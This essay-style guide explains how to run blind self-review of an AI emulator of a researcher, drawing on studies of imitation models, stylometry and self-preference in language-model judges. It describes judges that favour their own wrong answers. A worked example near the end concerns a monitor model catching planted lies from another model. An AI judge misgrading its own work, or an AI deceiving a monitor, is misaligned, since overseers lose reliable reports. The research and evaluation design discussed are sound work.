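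More training made the imitation model's answers look more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model trained on the largest dataset also used one 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. A second answer from ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time. Nearly all of the imitation model's answers also took on an authoritative tone. But factual accuracy fell with training. On a test of general knowledge, the smaller of two models dropped from 17 points to 10 and the larger from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, the best imitation model wrote a tidy overview, list and summary, but the technical content was wrong.

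The crowdworkers weren't experts and couldn't easily catch such errors. An original reviewing work in their own field should catch many more. The models were also tiny by current standards. An emulator built on a strong modern model may reason very well, but in that model's usual way, while writing in the original's style. Even if it deserved a high grade from the original, the organiser would be wrong to conclude that it thinks like the original.

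Imitation did improve accuracy when the training examples matched the test. The larger model's score rose from 20 points to 27 after training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions. By analogy, an emulator might reason much like the original on problems that the original has worked through in print but only sound like them on new ones, and a reviewer couldn't tell the difference from the style.

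### Running the check on an emulator

The organiser needs passages by the original that the emulator has never seen, in the same genre as the answers in the review. They can then measure how far each source's answers are from those passages in style. Suppose the original's own passages are 0.20 apart, the emulator's answers are 0.30 from them, and a general-purpose model's answers are 0.45 from them. The emulator then has a clear advantage in style. If its answers were 0.44 away, it would have almost no advantage on this measure. A close colleague's answers might be the nearest, in which case a preference for familiar style would favour the colleague.

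Low perplexity can't replace this comparison, because it only means that a language model can easily predict the text, and generic prose is easy to predict too.

Software can also respond to things that readers don't notice. An AI detector correctly labelled all six articles in Hanania's test, including the ones that fooled hundreds of people. And as Gupta and Ishihara point out, a text can fail a software test of authorship and still deceive a human reader. So the organiser should also ask a few people who know the original's writing which answers sound most like the original. The organiser shouldn't ask them which answers are best, since that would mix up style and quality, which the test is meant to separate. The original shouldn't take part, because they would see the answers before grading them.

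Colleagues can also point out giveaways like "Dave" and "Jerry". Schwitzgebel et al. removed some giveaways in advance by standardising quotation marks and dashes and keeping the model's answers about as long as Dennett's. An organiser should make such changes to every text, including the original's own.

To check for copying, the organiser can search the original's archive for strings of six or more words that also appear in the emulator's answers, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues did with Dennett's work. Running the same search on new writing by the original shows how much repetition is normal. Copied stock phrases matter less than copied sentences that make part of the argument, because the original may then be grading their own reasoning.

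## What language-model judges show about preference for familiar text

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and sometimes a model grades its own output alongside theirs. These judges are a useful comparison for blind self-review because researchers can measure how predictable a text is to a model, and on some tasks they know which answer is right. They can also run thousands of comparisons and retrain the judge.

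Many model judges pick their own answers more often than other judges or human readers pick them. Researchers call this self-preference, whatever the cause. Much of the self-preference in early studies turned out to occur because the judge's answer was better or because the judge made ordinary mistakes. The rest varies a lot between models and seems to depend partly on how familiar the text is to the judge.

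### Measuring familiarity with perplexity

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity summarises how surprising the actual words of a text are to the model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of words, and each p is the probability the model gave to a word after seeing the words before it. (In practice, models work with tokens, which are often parts of words.)

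Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4 to the four words in "The model failed again". Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the perplexity it would have if every word were a choice among four equally likely options. If the sentence ended with "anew" instead, and that word had a probability of 1/64, the perplexity would double to 8, even though the claim would be the same.

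Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model tends to generate words it assigns high probability. Low perplexity is therefore a reasonable sign that a text is familiar to a model.

### Recognition or familiarity

Two studies from 2024 proposed different explanations of self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then compare their own summaries with summaries by people or other models. For each pair, the score was:

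self-preference = p(own) / [p(own) + p(other)]

Here p(own) is the probability the judge assigned to the answer that its own summary was better. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The judges often changed their answer when the order of the summaries changed, so the researchers averaged the scores over both orders. They measured self-recognition with the same formula, but asked the judge which summary it had written.

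GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. It also favoured them much more strongly than human readers did. The readers chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

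The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. Models they trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same linear trend, so recognition and self-preference scores may be correlated for some other reason. A judge might also identify a text as its own because the text is predictable, much as people mistook an easily read word for one they remembered. In that case, familiarity would raise both scores.

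Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that familiarity is the main cause. They used conversations in which people had already compared replies from two chatbots, which gave them a human verdict to check the judge against:

bias = P(judge picks own | people prefer own) − P(judge picks other | people prefer other)

The formula takes the judge's rate of agreement with people when they prefer its reply and subtracts its rate of agreement when they prefer the other one. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where people preferred its reply, but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other. Its bias was 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520. Two of the other seven judges also showed a clear bias. The remaining five had scores fairly close to zero, and three of those slightly undervalued their own replies.

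Wataoka's team then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Most of the judges favored low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. When the perplexity difference was the same, whether the judge had written the reply had little effect for four of the six judges in this analysis. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the analysis doesn't explain GPT-4's bias, which was the largest they found.

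### When the judge's answer is better

Human votes are an imperfect standard, since people can also reward style. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers they could check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right and calculated two figures:

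- **Legitimate self-preference:** when the judge picked its own answer, how often was that answer right?
- **Harmful self-preference:** when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, how often did the judge still pick its own?

A judge can be right in most of the cases where it prefers its own answer and still usually prefer that answer when it is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model in the test, was right in 97% of the maths comparisons in which it chose its own answer. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

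A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 96 of 100 comparisons, and the judge picks its own answer in all 96 of those and in three of the other four. Then 96 of its 99 votes for itself (97%) are deserved, even though it voted for itself in 75% of the comparisons where its answer was wrong. The better a judge is at the task, the fewer wrong answers there are to examine.

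The same could be true of an original who gives the emulator high grades. Most of those grades may be deserved, but the original may still not reliably catch the emulator's errors. To find out, the organiser has to look separately at how the original grades answers with known flaws.

### Mistakes that look like self-preference

A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one may be unable to tell which is right, since it got the question wrong itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by checking whether the judge also picks the wrong answer when another model wrote it.

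Their baseline works as follows:

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right. (On open-ended tasks, other models decide which answer is better.)
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model that also got the question wrong.
4. Show the judge that model's wrong answer against the same right answer, and record the probability that it votes for the wrong one.
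5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

If several other models also failed the question, the researchers average the judge's votes for their answers. Any difference that remains is extra support for the judge's own wrong answer. Four of their results show how much this can vary:

| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong or worse answer | Vote for another model's | Difference in points |
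|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

With the baseline, Llama shows no reliable self-preference, though without it Llama would seem about as biased as the smaller Qwen model. The larger Qwen model still shows a lot of self-preference with the baseline. GPT-4 supported other models' worse summaries more than its own, although Panickssery's team had presented it as a clear case of self-preference in the original experiment.

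Roytburg and colleagues report that mistakes of this kind account for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, leaving 10.4%. The 89.6% is the share of votes for the judge's own wrong answers that also appears when the wrong answer is not its own. For the smaller Qwen model, that share is 32.7 out of 37.6, or 87%.

The average also combines widely different results. It matches the plain mean of the reductions for each judge and task, excluding the news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge was harder on its own wrong answers than on other models', and these offset the results of judges with a real bias. Qwen2.5-72B kept 31% of its apparent self-preference on the multiple-choice questions, three times the average share. About half of the results remained statistically significant after the correction.

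The baseline could be too strict if the other model's wrong answer is also familiar to the judge, because subtracting the baseline would then remove some of the effect of familiarity. Roytburg's team found similar results when they left out models from the judge's own family, and broadly similar results when they used only answers with the same mistake as the judge's. But answers from unrelated models can still share a generic AI style, so the remaining 10.4% is better evidence about a preference for the judge's own text than about one for familiar text in general.

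### Comparing judges on the same answer

Researchers can also check for bias by having different judges rank the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, a Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Someone who looked only at how often Qwen won would have missed this self-preference.

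Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) used this approach to test for familiarity without letting any model judge its own text. Each judge compared answers from four families of models, including another model from its own family. When the researchers simply compared how each judge treated the four families, Qwen seemed to favour its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all. But Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of about 7.6 points, and all four families had some bias, from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

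Answers from the judge's own family were also more predictable to it. Their average log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. They caution that this doesn't mean predictability caused 61% of the bias. Answers from the same family may share other qualities that the judge rewards.

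Pombal, Rei and Martins (*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026) found some self-preference even among the texts with the lowest perplexity. In that group, judges gave undeserved credit to their own output 1.48 times as often as to others' output on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 times as often on a health benchmark. The bias was also stronger when the judge identified the output as its own. In the medical study, however, telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced their self-preference. Recognition and familiarity probably both contribute, and their importance seems to depend on the model and the task.

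Some judges may like AI-written text in general. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. Having written a description itself made a model only 1.9 percentage points more likely to choose it on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Žatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public and came from other researchers.

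Language-model judges can also be biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had little preference either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently picked its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%.

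The baseline comes from pairs of other models' answers, and counts each answer in turn as the one the judge might favour. A general preference for long answers would therefore cancel out in the baseline but still favour the judge's own answers if they are long. Yang and colleagues say their method removes such preferences, but it seems to correct mainly for how often the judge's choice changes when the order of the answers changes. Some of the differences between the 20 models may then come from preferences unrelated to authorship.

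### Trying to remove the bias

If familiar wording causes self-preference, changing the wording should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They focused on cases where the judge had answered incorrectly and the other model correctly. A third model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, and human readers found no difference in quality.

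Even this small change made the judges worse at recognising their own answers and better at choosing the correct answer. In a follow-up with four more judges, accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. The same edits had much less effect when judges compared answers by two other models, so damage to the text is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to remove the advantage of familiar wording, but the judges became better at recognising their own answers and favoured their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judges picking the answer they agreed with when they could no longer go by style.

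Judges don't always favor the answer that matches their own, though. In another test, researchers paired the other model's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with an explanation written by the other model. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, even though it contradicted their original answer. Style may explain this, but the judges may also have found the reasons in their own explanations more convincing.

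Rewriting both texts may work better than rewriting one. Žatuchin describes a 2025 experiment by Zhi-Yuan Chen's team in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. At least half of the preference remained, which fits the idea that judges also favour the content of their own answers.

Other remedies have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. When Roytburg's team repeated this with their baseline, the benefit was inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning removed the remaining bias on multiple-choice questions but was associated with a larger bias on maths problems, 18.9 points instead of 9.4. Yang's team reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges choose the better of two answers on each of five criteria: relevance,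 accuracy, depth, logic and clarity.

### What applies to human reviewers

Tests of human reviewers also need a baseline. Suppose an original passes 40% of the emulator's flawed answers and 35% of equally flawed answers by a general-purpose model. Familiar style could then explain only the five-point difference. Without the second figure, an organiser would blame style for errors that the original makes with any text.

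This matters especially with an emulator, because it may have learned the original researcher's blind spots. If both overlook the same objection, the original will pass the emulator's argument, but might also pass a stranger's argument with the same gap. The flaws in the two arguments therefore have to be similar in kind as well as in seriousness. Otherwise, the emulator could seem to benefit from its style when it has only made the mistakes the original is worst at spotting.

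Grades from equally expert colleagues provide a second check, as other listeners' ratings did in the voice experiments. But neither check can separate the effect of style from the effects of agreement or better understanding.

The difference between recognition and familiarity also applies to people, but somewhat differently. A model judge normally has no memory of writing an answer and can recognise it only from the text, whereas a researcher may remember writing a paragraph or having an idea. Swapping a few words might confuse a model, but is unlikely to hide an argument that the researcher spent a month on. The researcher can't remember writing an emulator's new sentences, so any advantage these have must come from something other than memory, including the mistaken belief that the researcher wrote them.

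Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing result suggests that changing the wording may not remove the bias. An original already agrees with much of what an emulator says, and if every answer were in the same style, that agreement could influence the grades more. People may not react as the models did, but an organiser should measure agreement separately before concluding that a rewrite has made the review fair.

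People tend to read predictable words faster, but what is predictable to a language model may not be to a particular researcher, so perplexity is not a measure of human reading ease. Someone who writes in short, blunt sentences can be irritated by generic AI prose with very low perplexity, and might have no trouble with a dense, high-perplexity paragraph of their own jargon. Models and people can also differ widely in what they prefer, as with the product descriptions, where the models overwhelmingly chose text that most people rejected.

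A model trained on the original's writing would give a more personal measure, because the original's usual phrases would be easier for it to predict. But their usual topics and opinions would also be easier to predict, so high predictability wouldn't show that style was the reason, or that the original found the text easy to read. An organiser could assess ease of reading by timing the original or asking how easy each answer was to follow, though the original may not notice all of the ease that affects a grade.

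## Rewriting the texts so that style cannot decide

If the emulator sounds more like the original than its competitors do, the organiser can reword the answers before the review. The rewording should keep each argument intact and leave no source sounding more like the original than another. This is hard to do well because language models often change an argument when they reword it, and some of an expert's stylistic habits are part of the argument.

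### Three ways to prepare the texts

A neutral rewrite puts every answer into wording typical of no particular author. This removes the emulator's stylistic advantage and makes the source harder to guess. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 researchers blindly reviewed research ideas from other researchers and from a model. A language model had first converted all the ideas to one style and format. In a small test, expert judges then told AI ideas from human ones with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. By contrast, four experts in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones.

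Neutral wording doesn't guarantee accurate grades, though. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out one idea. Other experts then blindly reviewed the finished projects, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

The organiser could instead rewrite every answer in the original's style. The original would read everything in the prose they find easiest, which may help with difficult arguments. But if familiar prose makes people less critical, the original would be too lenient with every answer. The imitations may vary in quality, and an exaggerated one would stand out. When Mahbub and Feng gave each model judge two answers in its own style, the judge favoured its own wrong answers more often.

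In a style swap, the original would read the emulator's argument and a general-purpose model's argument, each written in both the emulator's usual style and the general-purpose model's style. Of the three methods, only this one shows whether the grade depends on the argument or the wording. But it doubles the number of texts, and the original may notice that two of them make the same argument.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to test model judges. They produced 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas, including a plain version, a paraphrase, an overconfident version and one with a logical flaw. The judges scored a strong idea in plain prose above a weak idea in persuasive prose only 55% of the time. Human experts may do better, but it isn't safe to assume they do.

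A neutral rewrite is probably the best default for comparing reasoning. An organiser who also wants to know whether style affects this particular original can swap the styles of some answers.

### The procedure

Whichever method the organiser chooses, each answer should go through the same four steps:

1. Someone other than the original lists the claims in the answer and the steps between them. The list records how confident the author is in each claim and where the argument has gaps.
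2. A person or a model rewrites the answer, changing only wording and layout.
3. A second reader, who has not seen the list, makes a new one from the rewritten answer. The organiser compares the two lists and corrects the rewrite where they differ.
4. The organiser measures whether the original's style has gone. If it hasn't, the answer goes back to the second step.

Having the second reader tick off the items on the first list would be quicker and would catch missing claims, but it could easily miss new ones. In the study of research ideas, the first author checked that each rewritten human proposal preserved all its original content, which has the same weakness.

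The organiser should rewrite every text, even those that already sound neutral. Otherwise, the researcher may be comparing rewritten answers with untouched ones. The rewriting model should not be the emulator or one of its competitors, since its own answers would then come through almost unchanged. Neither the readers nor the rewriter should know which source wrote each answer.

Si and colleagues allowed their model to change wording and formatting, but prohibited it from dropping examples, clarifications or details in brackets. Their instruction is a useful starting point, but it also required the model to replace any mention of an older version of Claude or LLaMA with the latest one. This changes the content, and could make a true claim false in an argument about what a particular model can do.

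### How rewriting changes an argument

A rewrite can repair a weak argument. Suppose an answer goes straight from "the test found no problem" to "the model is safe". A rewriter may add that the test covers all the important cases, because the sentence reads better with a reason in it. The researcher being emulated would then credit the emulator with a step it left out.

Models add content even when asked only to polish a text. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) asked three models to paraphrase scientific peer reviews written by people, then had GPT-4o compare each sentence of the paraphrases with the original review. Depending on the model, 8% to 14% of the sentences contained a point that the original supported only partly or not at all. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of these, but even at half that rate, a page-long answer would often contain a new point.

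Rewriting can also remove or reverse a qualification. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps". The edited sentence kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so it no longer made sense.

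The third danger is that the rewriting model imposes its own style. Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. Edits by different models moved the essays in much the same direction, so switching to another model may not help. A rewritten text may also be more persuasive even if its claims have not changed. *CLEAR* (2025), a set of 57 measures for arguments that models have rewritten, scores rhetorical effect separately from meaning.

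The organiser can partly deal with this by comparing rewritten texts only with other rewritten texts. *RATE* (2024) does this to test how a feature such as sentiment affects a model's scores. A language model rewrites each text to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. If the first rewrite had changed nothing else, the second would restore the original scores. It often doesn't, so *RATE* compares the once-rewritten text with the twice-rewritten one instead of the original.

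In a style swap, the emulator's untouched answer is therefore the wrong version to show the original. The organiser should put it into neutral wording and then back into the original's style. Both versions will then carry traces of the rewriter. The paraphrases in the study by Ji and colleagues serve a similar purpose. Their measure of style bias is:

bias = average of |(styled − plain) − (paraphrased − plain)|

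Each word stands for the score that version received. The plain scores cancel out, leaving the difference between the styled version and the paraphrase. Any effect that rewriting has on both versions also cancels out. However, the measure ignores the direction of the difference, so random variation in the scores also raises its value.

### Style that belongs to the argument

An expert might object to rewriting the texts because a good researcher's style is part of their reasoning. Good researchers define terms carefully, hedge where the evidence is thin and choose examples that expose a problem. A rewrite that removes these habits would make a good answer worse, and would do more harm to an emulator that had learned to think well than to one that had learned only to sound right.

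The objection is correct about some features of style. Zou and colleagues removed first-person wording, hedges and emphatic adjectives from AI-written review sentences, then reduced each sentence to a plain statement without recommendations or evaluation. The score of software that identified the source of an idea fell from about 90% to about 60%. This rewriting was reasonable for finding out what the software relied on, but a rewrite for blind self-review has to keep the hedges because they are part of the claims.

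A simple test is to ask whether a critic would have to reply differently if the feature changed. If so, it belongs to the argument. Most habits have one part to keep and another to remove:

| Feature | Keep | Remove or standardise |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What the term includes and excludes | A pet name for an ordinary idea |
| Hedges | How confident the author is | The author's favourite way of saying so |
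| Examples | Cases that provide evidence or explain a step | Anecdotes and jokes that do neither |
| Order | Steps that depend on earlier steps | A habit of opening with a question |
| Open problems | Any admission that something is unresolved | Stock phrases for admitting it |
| Layout | Equations that the argument uses | Lists, headings and unusual punctuation |

The organiser can agree on a few standard hedges in advance. "I'd bet", "my guess is" and "it seems likely" might all become "probably", as long as the author uses them to express about the same confidence.

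Open problems are a harder case. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) compares research ideas from four sources, all in the same format and of similar length. The researchers removed notes in which their own system flagged unresolved design choices, because no other source included such notes and the researchers expected judges to penalise the honesty. This makes sense when comparing ideas, but blind self-review should keep these notes because an original needs to know whether the emulator identifies the weak points in its own argument.

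The comparison also required equations in every method section. If an answer has none, the rewriter has to add some. Matching length causes the same problem when the rewriter has to pad a short answer.

Some features are both recognisable and necessary, such as a thought experiment that the original made famous. The organiser should keep them and record which answers use them. Rewriting also can't hide differences in the ideas themselves. For example, Zou and colleagues found that 28% of human points in peer reviews relied on knowledge from outside the paper, compared with 2.7% of AI points.

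### Measuring whether the style has gone

Software can estimate how similar two texts are in style by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One widely used program, LUAR, produces 512 numbers per text. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts so that texts by the same person get similar embeddings even when the subjects differ. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine:

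similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in a by the matching number in b and adds the results. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, because the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is 0.

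These scores need a reference point, which comes from a study of people editing AI drafts. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people write things such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote two texts alone and edited four drafts by the model o4-mini to sound more like themselves. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, reanalysed the data and compared each text with a sample that the same participant had written alone:

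| Text compared with the participant's own writing | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The model's draft | 0.498 |
| The draft after the participant edited it | 0.546 |
| Another text the participant wrote alone | 0.701 |

Two texts by the same person score about 0.70 for similarity, while a generic AI draft scores 0.50. Editing closed about a quarter of that gap. A model may be better at producing the styles for a swap, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored about 0.65 when they wrote the texts themselves from one sample of the person's writing.

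The participants, however, felt on average that the edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone. By the software's measure, the edited drafts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' own, by 1.43 standard deviations (1.07 in the reanalysis, which averaged slightly differently). Across the drafts and the edited versions, the correlation between how much participants felt a text sounded like them and how similar the software measured it to be to their own writing was only 0.24.

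Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may have missed some traces of AI style, or that the software may respond to features people don't care about. The participants had also supplied the details and worked on the drafts, which could make a text feel like theirs whatever its style, but an original would have done neither for an emulator's answer. Even so, a low score alone doesn't show that the style has gone, so after the rewriting the organiser should ask colleagues again which answers sound most like the original.

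Before relying on the software, the organiser should check that it can recognise the original's writing. A program that can't tell the original's memos from a colleague's will indicate that the style has gone even when it hasn't. Baumler and colleagues tested six programs by giving each one a text and having it look for the same person's other text among 81. LUAR ranked the right one first 45% of the time and the weakest program 23%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

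Experiments on disguising authorship suggest how well rewriting can hide a writer's style. In 2012, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt reported that people could defeat authorship software almost completely by changing how they wrote. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2022) repeated the work with new participants and added the control group that the first study lacked. Each participant supplied about 6,500 words of earlier writing, then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood. The control group wrote normally, some participants tried to hide their style in any way they liked, and others imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy.

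With ten candidate authors, the software identified about 40% of people who wrote normally. Hiding one's style and imitating McCarthy each reduced this to about 20%, still twice the 10% expected from guessing. The effect is real but smaller than the first study implied. Brennan's team had compared the disguised essays with people's existing writing, where the software could also use the topic to identify the author. The new groups had only 17 to 27 people each.

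Wang, Juola and Riddell also tried automatic translation into another language and back. Going through Japanese lowered accuracy about as much as imitating McCarthy did. Most sentences kept their meaning, but one that mentioned a grocery store five minutes from a woman's house lost the store and said that she "came from her house 5 minutes from her house". Smaller changes, such as the loss of "just" from a sentence saying that many people "just use apps" to get food, would be easier to miss in an argument. The translations date from about 2019 and newer systems should do better, but their translations still need the second reader's check.

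Some trace of style will probably survive, so the aim is only that, after rewriting, the emulator's answers are no closer in style to the original's writing than the other answers are.

### One paragraph from start to finish

Suppose the original is a chatty writer and the emulator produces this:

> Say we get a second model to flag lies, where a "lie" is anything the first model outputs but internally marks as false, and it catches 95 of the 100 lies we plant. That's a good result, but we wrote those lies, and they're probably clumsier than a model's own. I'd bet it catches a smaller share of the model's own lies, so we shouldn't drop the human spot checks yet.

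The first reader lists six items:

1. A lie is a statement that the first model internally represents as false.
2. The second model caught 95 of 100 planted lies.
3. People wrote the planted lies.
4. Those lies are probably easier to catch than a model's own.
5. The second model would therefore probably catch a smaller share of real lies.
6. Developers should keep human spot checks for now.

The reader also notes that the answer gives no evidence for item 4 and doesn't address whether spot checks would catch the lies the second model misses.

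A language model then produces a neutral version:

An automated detector caught 95% of planted falsehoods. It will do worse in real use, because the planted falsehoods were written by humans and are less subtle than model-generated deception. Human spot checks therefore remain essential, since they catch errors that automated systems miss.

This rewrite sounds professional, and an original might well grade it higher. But the second reader's list doesn't match the first reader's. The rewrite drops the definition, so "falsehoods" could include honest mistakes, and it drops both uses of "probably". It also changes "for now" to "essential" and adds a claim about what spot checks catch, which fills one of the gaps the first reader noted.

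The organiser corrects the rewrite:

A second model flags lies, meaning statements that the first model internally represents as false. It caught 95 of 100 planted lies. People wrote those lies, which are probably easier to catch than a model's own, so the second model would probably catch a smaller share of real lies. Developers should keep human spot checks for now.

The second reader has already seen one version, so a third person makes a new list. The new list has the same six items and the same two gaps. "Nice!" and "in the wild" are gone, but the definition and the hedges remain.

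One paragraph is too short for a dependable style score, so the organiser pools all the answers from each source. Suppose the emulator's answers had an average similarity of 0.64 to the original's writing before rewriting, and the general-purpose model's had 0.50. After rewriting, the figures are 0.53 and 0.52. Two colleagues who know the original's writing also can't tell which set sounds more like it, so the neutral versions are ready for review.

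For a style swap, the organiser would also turn the neutral version back into the original's style:

> Suppose a second model flags lies, meaning statements the first model makes but internally represents as false. It caught 95 of the 100 we planted, but people wrote those, so they're probably easier to catch than a model's own. I suspect it would catch a smaller share of the real ones, so I think we should keep the human spot checks for now.

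This version also needs checking against the list. Its "so" presents the fact that people wrote the lies as a reason to think the lies are easier to catch. The emulator's answer arguably implied that, but the first reader listed the two as separate claims. The readers have to decide which interpretation is right and use it in both styles, or the original researcher will grade two slightly different arguments.

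## Choosing the questions, the order and the instructions

Even well-prepared texts can produce misleading grades if the organiser asks the wrong question. The grades may also depend on which texts the original reads together. Instructions can reduce the bias towards familiar material, but the ones that work best in experiments mostly have to be given before people first see a claim, and the original first saw many of the emulator's claims years ago.

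### What to ask

The question "Would I have written this?" covers style as well as content, so a researcher who says yes because the sentences sound like their own has answered it correctly. A yes suggests that the emulator imitates the researcher well, but it is weak evidence that the argument works, since the researcher has presumably written some bad arguments too.

"Is this sound?" is about the argument, so if familiar wording raises the grade, that is a bias. But logicians call an argument sound only if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. An original could therefore answer no because a step fails or because they doubt a premise, and the organiser needs to know which.

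When asked "Which do you prefer?", the original may pick an answer for its reasoning, its conclusion or its prose. That is fine for choosing an assistant they would enjoy working with, but the organiser can't learn from it which model reasons better.

It is safer to ask several narrower questions:

| Question | What the answer can establish |
|---|---|
| Before reading: what is your own answer, and how sure are you? | How far the original already agreed |
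| Does each step follow? Which step is weakest? | Whether the original finds the reasoning good |
| Which premises do you doubt? | Whether a low grade comes from disagreement about the facts |
| Would you spend a month testing this idea? | Whether the original would act on the answer |
| Would you have reached this conclusion for these reasons? | Whether the emulator seems to think like the original |
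| Could these sentences be yours? | Whether it writes like the original |

The original should answer the first question days before the review, so that the texts can't influence the answer. The last two questions should come after every grade is in, because someone who has just asked themselves whether they could have written a paragraph will probably read the next one with authorship in mind.

Separate questions don't guarantee independent judgements. Scoring on five criteria reduced the self-preference of Yang's model judges but didn't eliminate it. Asking for the weakest step also gives a colleague something to check. An original who gives an answer full marks but can't identify its weakest step may not have examined it closely.

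A confidence rating is a poor substitute because, as *The illusory certainty* notes, repetition makes people more confident in their judgements of a claim as well as more likely to believe it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar texts in one session

The obvious way to compare an emulator with its competitors is to mix their answers together. Unfortunately, this may be when familiarity matters most.

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009), in *Mix me a list*, showed people some items and later had them rate either a mix of repeated and new items or only repeated ones. Repetition strongly raised liking and judged truth in the mixed lists, but both effects disappeared when every item was a repeat.

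In *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) argue that people respond less to how easy something is to process than to whether it is easier than they expected. In a list of repeats, the items are presumably still easy to process, but their ease doesn't stand out.

Expectations can also come from what people have just done. In an experiment that Wänke and Hansen describe, people completed four tasks that got steadily harder or steadily easier, then thought of either two or eight arguments about internet voting. Thinking of two is easy, and people usually find a position more convincing after listing two arguments for it than after listing eight. In this experiment, that happened only when the ease or difficulty of the argument task went against the trend of the earlier tasks.

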